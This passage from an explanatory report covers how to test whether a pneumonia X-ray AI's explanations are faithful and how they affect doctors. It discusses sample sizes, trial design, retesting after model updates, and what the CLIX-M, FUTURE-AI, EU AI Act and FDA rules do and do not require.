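The team can only guess the correlation until it has run a pilot. If it were 0.3, each group would need 592 readings and 60 doctors. Testing each doctor both with and without the explanation would usually reduce these numbers, because the study would compare each doctor with herself. The team would then have to rule out practice effects.

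If a study designed to detect a rise of 15 points finds no significant difference, that doesn't show the explanation is safe. Passing stage 4 requires the whole confidence interval to lie below the limit, which usually takes more doctors. The lower rows of the table assume that doctors follow 30% of wrong advice with or without the explanation. All rows use 80% power and a correlation of 0.1.

| What the study should do | Independent readings per group | After correction | Doctors per group |
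|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a rise from 30% to 45% | 160 | 304 | 31 |
| Rule out a rise of 10 points or more | 330 | 627 | 63 |
| Rule out a rise of 5 points or more | 1,319 | 2,507 | 251 |

The 10-point limit in the plan is a compromise. A rise of 9 points would be bad for patients, but ruling it out reliably could take more doctors than a hospital can recruit.

The study also needs a good range of wrong cases. If all the doctors saw the same ten, two unusually persuasive explanations could decide the result, and recruiting more doctors wouldn't help. If about 60 wrong cases were shared among the 31 doctors in a group, about five doctors would read each case.

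Another group could see a fake explanation, such as a heatmap from a different patient. If doctors do as well with fake pneumonia heatmaps as with real ones, the content of the real ones isn't helping them. Savage, Sulam and colleagues (2026), in a framework for explainable AI published in the *American Journal of Roentgenology*, cite an experiment with a sham aneurysm detector that missed nearly every aneurysm. Radiologists shown its heatmaps did no worse than radiologists shown heatmaps from a high-performing model.

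### Why the study needs extra wrong cases

The pneumonia system is wrong for 10 patients in 100. At that rate, each doctor would have to read 100 cases to see ten wrong answers, and 62 doctors would have to do 6,200 readings in total. If the system's answers were wrong in a third of the cases they read, each doctor could read 30, for a total of 1,860.

The wrong answers should be the system's own mistakes. A researcher could create more by reversing correct answers, but these might be easier to spot than real mistakes, and the system would never have produced the explanations that went with them.

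If the system is wrong more often in a study than in the clinic, doctors who notice will check its advice more carefully than they normally would. The study would then underestimate how often doctors follow wrong advice. Its estimate of the explanation's effect could also be wrong, because an explanation may matter more or less to a doctor who is already suspicious.

Extra wrong cases also distort overall accuracy, even when behaviour stays the same. In this invented example, the explanation makes doctors more likely to accept any answer:

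| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Right decisions in the study (1 in 3 wrong) | Right decisions in the clinic (1 in 10 wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 95% | 70% | 86.7% | 92.5% |
| With explanation | 99% | 55% | 84.3% | 94.6% |

The explanation seems harmful in the study but helpful in the clinic, even though the doctors behave the same way in both. The researchers should therefore calculate total errors using the system's real error rate, and state how much more weight they give a missed pneumonia than an unnecessary treatment.

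This calculation can't correct for doctors becoming suspicious when wrong answers are more frequent than normal. As a partial remedy, the researchers could begin with 20 or 30 cases at the normal error rate, then increase the rate and check whether doctors become more cautious. A better answer requires a trial in ordinary use.

### The silent trial and the prospective trial

In a silent trial, the system runs on real patients, but their doctors don't see its output. This can expose faults that don't show up in a tidy set of test cases, such as films that arrive after the note or explanations that take too long to appear. The team can also repeat the deletion tests on the hospital's latest films. Before the trial starts, the team should decide what to do if the system finds a pneumonia that the doctor seems to have missed. A separate radiologist could review such cases, with authority to alert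 the doctor.

The target of 3,000 patients comes from a rule of thumb. If an error doesn't occur in n patients, the upper 95% confidence limit for its true rate is about 3 ÷ n. Seeing no mismatched explanations in 3,000 patients would mean the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. A busy hospital might still want a larger trial, because a mismatched explanation could mislead a doctor about a very sick patient.

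A silent trial can't show how doctors respond to the tool, so the next stage puts it into use. This could start with a few doctors under close supervision, to find problems with the screen and the workflow. A larger randomised trial would follow, and it should assign doctors or whole departments, rather than individual patients, to each version of the tool. If patients were randomised instead, a doctor who learned from the explanations that the system often ignores the film would remember this when treating patients assigned to the version without explanations.

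The trial can no longer over-represent cases with wrong advice, so it would need about 3,040 patients per group to get 304 readings of wrong advice in each, assuming the same number of such cases per doctor. A panel that doesn't know which version each doctor saw should determine whether each patient had pneumonia.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a review from September 2026, proposes comparing the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, and the prediction with an explanation and a measure of uncertainty. It also proposes recording when doctors override the system and which groups of patients the system fails. The third version is a good addition because an uncertainty estimate might reduce reliance on wrong answers more than any explanation would, but including it would mean recruiting 50% more patients.

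### Testing again after an update

A new version of a model can be just as accurate as the old one but use different features, so an accuracy check isn't enough. After every change, the hospital should repeat the film swaps and deletion tests on a fixed set of patients, plus some recent ones. If it used only the fixed set, developers could gradually tune the system to pass.

The explanation tool includes the screen, the wording and the instructions, and a change to any of these can alter what doctors do. The plan proposes different repeats for different changes:

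- A new scanner or type of clinical note calls for the technical tests on patients from the new source.
- A retrained model calls for the technical tests at every hospital and a short silent trial.
- A new kind of explanation, or wording that makes a stronger claim, calls for another reader study.
- A new language model behind the written text counts as a new explanation, even if the diagnostic model hasn't changed.

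Monthly monitoring can detect a gradual change in how doctors behave. Suppose they rejected 70% of wrong answers in the trial, and the hospital can identify 100 wrong answers each month. The monthly figure would usually vary between about 61% and 79% by chance alone. A fall to 55% should prompt an investigation, but a fall to 65% might be due to chance unless it continued. These figures will arrive late because the hospital learns that an answer was wrong only after further tests or follow-up, and it will never discover some mistakes.

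Savage and colleagues suggest that some tools could adapt their explanations to individual users' preferences, and say that hospitals would then have to keep checking reliability. These checks would be essential because training on users' preferences could make explanations more plausible without making them more faithful.

### What the guidelines cover

Several published guidelines overlap with parts of this plan, but none sets a threshold for faithfulness that an explanation must pass before clinical use.

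The most specific is the checklist in *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M) for AI-powered clinical decision support* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025), where XAI means explainable AI. Its 14 items include the explanation's purpose, whether clinicians find it relevant and coherent, how stable it is, and its limitations. Clinicians rate some of these on four-point scales. The "correctness" item compares the explanation with a known right answer, such as the diseased region of an image. A plausible heatmap from the note-only model could get full marks on correctness and coherence, even though that model doesn't use the film.

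Brankovic and colleagues also advise that clinicians' screens should normally show only highly relevant factors that clinicians can act on. This would keep the screen simple, but it could also hide a model's reliance on a hospital's marker, which is what the doctor would most need to know. Brankovic and colleagues describe their checklist as provisional and plan to consult a wider group of experts. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics*, from August 2026, says that its framework still needs prospective validation and that no validated instrument covers both technical fidelity and clinical relevance.

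*FUTURE-AI* (2025) is broader, with 30 recommendations by an international group of 117 experts on the design, testing and use of medical AI. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence for enhanced veterinary diagnostics*, *FUTURE-AI* doesn't require every system to be explainable, but asks developers to discuss the need for explanations before they build the model. Of these guidelines, *FUTURE-AI* comes closest to recommending the first four stages of the plan, because it calls for testing whether explanations are correct and then how they affect users. It doesn't set a pass mark and isn't legally binding.

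DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI are guidelines for what researchers should report. DECIDE-AI covers small, early studies of decision-support systems in live use, and its items include how the system presented its output and how far users agreed with it. CONSORT-AI covers randomised trials, and its items include the version of the system, how the trial handled poor or missing inputs, how the output contributed to decisions, and an analysis of the system's errors. Researchers evaluating the pneumonia system could follow either guideline in full without testing whether the system's heatmaps were faithful.

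Savage and colleagues' framework puts technical robustness first, followed by adapting the explanation to its users and matching it to the clinical task. Robustness here includes checking that an explanation changes when the model or input changes. They also divide the work among developers, vendors and hospitals, which is useful because a hospital usually can't randomise the weights of a model it has bought.

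### European Union law

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, what it can provide to help explain its output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias, and override the system.

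Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in certain decisions about them, and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes have harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers most of the uses listed in Annex III and no others. That list includes triage of emergency patients, but not medical diagnosis in general. Diagnostic software usually counts as high-risk by a separate route, because it is a regulated medical device. A patient wrongly diagnosed with pneumonia would therefore not normally have this right, unless the hospital also used the system for emergency triage.

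None of the three articles explicitly requires proof that an explanation is faithful. A developer could argue that a heatmap helps doctors interpret the output, and the Act doesn't say how to test that. A regulator could reply that an unfaithful heatmap prevents correct interpretation, but that reply would rely on the Act's general wording. The EU's medical device regulation may offer a more direct objection, because it prohibits misleading claims that a device has properties it lacks. Labelling an unfaithful heatmap "what the AI used" could well be such a claim.

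A law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the dates in 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports its publication on 24 July, with entry into force three days later. The main duties for high-risk systems, including Articles 13 and 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to medical devices. The device date is a year later than the original one. (MedTech Europe, an industry association, describes it as a delay from August 2026, but that was the original date for Annex III.)

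The Omnibus did not postpone Article 86, so it appears to apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But patients may be unable to use it before December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk take effect.

The Omnibus left medical devices directly subject to the AI Act. Team-NB, which represents the organisations that assess devices for the European market, says developers will still go through one combined assessment under the Act and the device rules. The European Commission can limit the Act's requirements where device law already imposes similar ones, according to a legal analysis of the provisional agreement published on Mondaq. The law firm Taylor Wessing describes a further proposal, still pending when it wrote, that would make device law the main framework. A developer planning for 2028 therefore can't be sure that the current division between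 the two laws will last.

### United States rules

In the United States, an explanation can affect whether software counts as a medical device. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from FDA device regulation if it meets four conditions. One is that a health professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them. Another is that the software doesn't acquire, process or analyse a medical image or certain kinds of signal.

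The pneumonia system analyses an X-ray, so it is a medical device regardless of how well it explains its output. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software to be more flexible about software that gives a single recommendation, but software that analyses images is still not excluded from the definition of a device.

A program that used only the clinical note and blood results might qualify. To support independent review, the FDA recommends describing in plain language the software's purpose, intended users and patients, inputs, logic, underlying data and validation, along with the relevant facts about the patient. The list is sensible, but it concerns whether the doctor could reach the recommendation herself. She might do so from a written explanation that cites the right guideline and symptoms, even if the model used neither.

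The FDA has no general rule requiring developers of medical device software to prove that an explanation is faithful. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA on a predetermined change control plan, which lists future changes to the model and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer could voluntarily include deletion tests and film swaps in this plan.

A hospital therefore can't take either FDA authorisation or European approval as evidence that a heatmap shows what the model used. It can ask the vendor for the results of the technical tests before it buys the system, and require in the contract that they be repeated after each update.
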